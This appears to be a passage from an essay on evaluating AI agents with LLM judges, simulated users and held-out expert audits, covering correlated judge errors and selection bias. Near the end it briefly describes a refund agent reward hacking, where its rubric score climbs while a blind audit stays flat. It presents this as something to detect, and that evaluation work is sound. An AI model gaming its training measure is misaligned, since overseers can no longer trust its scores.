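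Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, need only two tests, provided that both are applied to two populations with different rates of the disease. Two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, or six in total. That matches the number of unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each population. This count assumes that the tests make independent errors and are equally accurate in both populations.

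They tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. It estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The differences are well within the margin of error. The confirmed cases came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so the check isn't fully independent, but it is much better evidence than a good fit alone.

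An evaluator could do the same with two judges and two groups of refund requests, such as first and third complaints. The assumption that each judge is equally accurate across the two groups looks doubtful here, because a judge that handles ordinary complaints well may be poor at recognizing when a repeated one has become serious.

These methods also assume that every case has one true category. *AGORA* (2026) notes that if quality is a matter of degree, Dawid and Skene's model is wrong and settles on whichever set of categories fits the ratings best. The model would also treat legitimate disagreement as error. If six experts would always escalate a third complaint and four would always answer it directly, it will probably rate the four as inaccurate.

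### Judges that share mistakes

The larger problem is that the calculation above assumes independent errors. Suppose judges A and B are each right 70 percent of the time and always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both overrate polite refusals. Judge C is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently. A and B agree on every run, and each agrees with C on 66 percent of runs. The calculation then gives A and B an accuracy of 100 percent and C an accuracy of 66 percent, which ranks the best judge last.

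Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if judges' errors may depend on one another in any way, we can't learn anything about the true pass rate from their agreement alone. Judges whose votes are unrelated to whether a run is good or bad could produce any pattern of agreement, so the data would fit every true pass rate from 0 to 100 percent.

Outside information narrows the range. If an expert sample shows that the judge's sensitivity is at least 95 percent and its specificity is at least 80 percent, an observed rate of 70 percent means the true rate is between 62.5 and 73.7 percent. A similar bound works for a panel of judges. If the judges unanimously pass 60 percent of runs, and experts find that at least 90 percent of those runs are good, then at least 54 percent of all runs are good, however strongly the judges' errors are related.

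Several studies show that language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When one of these models judged others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

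Statisticians summarize such overlap as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, ten judges count as ten, and if r is 1, they count as one.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
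| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's study, nine AI judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The study treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, but those people often disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may have been defensible minority readings.

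A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three frontier models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time. But the second and third opinions added little, and all three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adding five weaker open models to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent.

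Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning, to grade texts against rubrics. On Jev's most confident errors, ordinary judge models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. The human raters had disagreed on most of these cases. They may also have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention, in which case better rubrics could remove some of the shared errors.

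Disagreement among judges is therefore an unreliable sign of error. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement is zero when a panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to model the dependence between judges directly. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer's proof implies that any such method must replace the independence assumption with another assumption or with outside evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, which again requires paying an expert.

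### Whether one method predicts another

We could trust a simulated score more if it predicted what people think of the same agent, or how the agent later behaves at work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tests the first by comparing 451 people with 31 simulators in the customer's role on τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers. The simulators' feedback was uniformly positive, while people also expressed dissatisfaction. The program's score for completing the task was unrelated to how good people thought the agent was.

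That doesn't make the program's score wrong, because the program checks only the result. An employer who also cares about how the agent treats the customer has to measure that too.

*Lost in Simulation* reports a similar study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, and the paper describes them as unreliable proxies. In both studies, people and simulators worked on test tasks, so neither shows whether an agent that escalates well in a simulation will still do so after six months in a real support team.

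Personnel researchers can answer that kind of question about people by comparing the test scores and job performance of thousands of employees. An employer testing agents may have only ten versions to compare. If simulated and real performance correlated at 0.6 across those ten, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the result would be compatible with no relationship.

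Using many cases would work better than using many agents. The employer could build simulated copies of 300 real refund requests and have experts review how one agent handled both versions, without telling them which was real. If the agent fails to escalate the same requests in both, the simulation is a useful guide to that decision. If it fails mostly in the real ones, the simulated customers are probably too easy to deal with.

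### Keeping one measure out of training

A measure gives better evidence about a trained model if it wasn't used in training. For the refund agent, a developer could train on rubric scores and keep a blind expert audit out of training. If the rubric score rises from 70 to 85 percent while the audit score stays at 67 percent, the developer should suspect reward hacking. A second judge model would be a weaker safeguard, since it may overrate the same polite refusals as the first.

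The held-out measure still becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose among models. Suppose 20 versions of the agent all have a true pass rate of 60 percent, and experts audit 100 cases from each. The scores will vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will average about 69 percent. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the score will overstate the true pass rate by about nine points on average. If the developer keeps making new versions and choosing among them on the same cases, the agent also becomes fitted to those cases.

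Auditing the chosen version on 100 new cases removes the luck, so its expected score returns to 60 percent, but any bias in the reviewers remains. If they slightly overrate apologetic replies, the more apologetic versions will keep winning, however often the developer replaces the cases. To detect this bias, the developer needs different reviewers or a different kind of evidence, such as how many customers dispute the charge with their bank.

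The developer can keep the audit useful for longer by consulting it only before a release, and by telling the training team whether the agent passed without sharing its scores on individual cases. But these limits make it harder to fix the mistakes the audit finds. If the audit shows that the agent never escalates a third complaint, the developer will want to add a check to the rubric and train on it. That is a sensible fix, but the agent will then have practised third complaints, so the next audit has to look for mistakes elsewhere.
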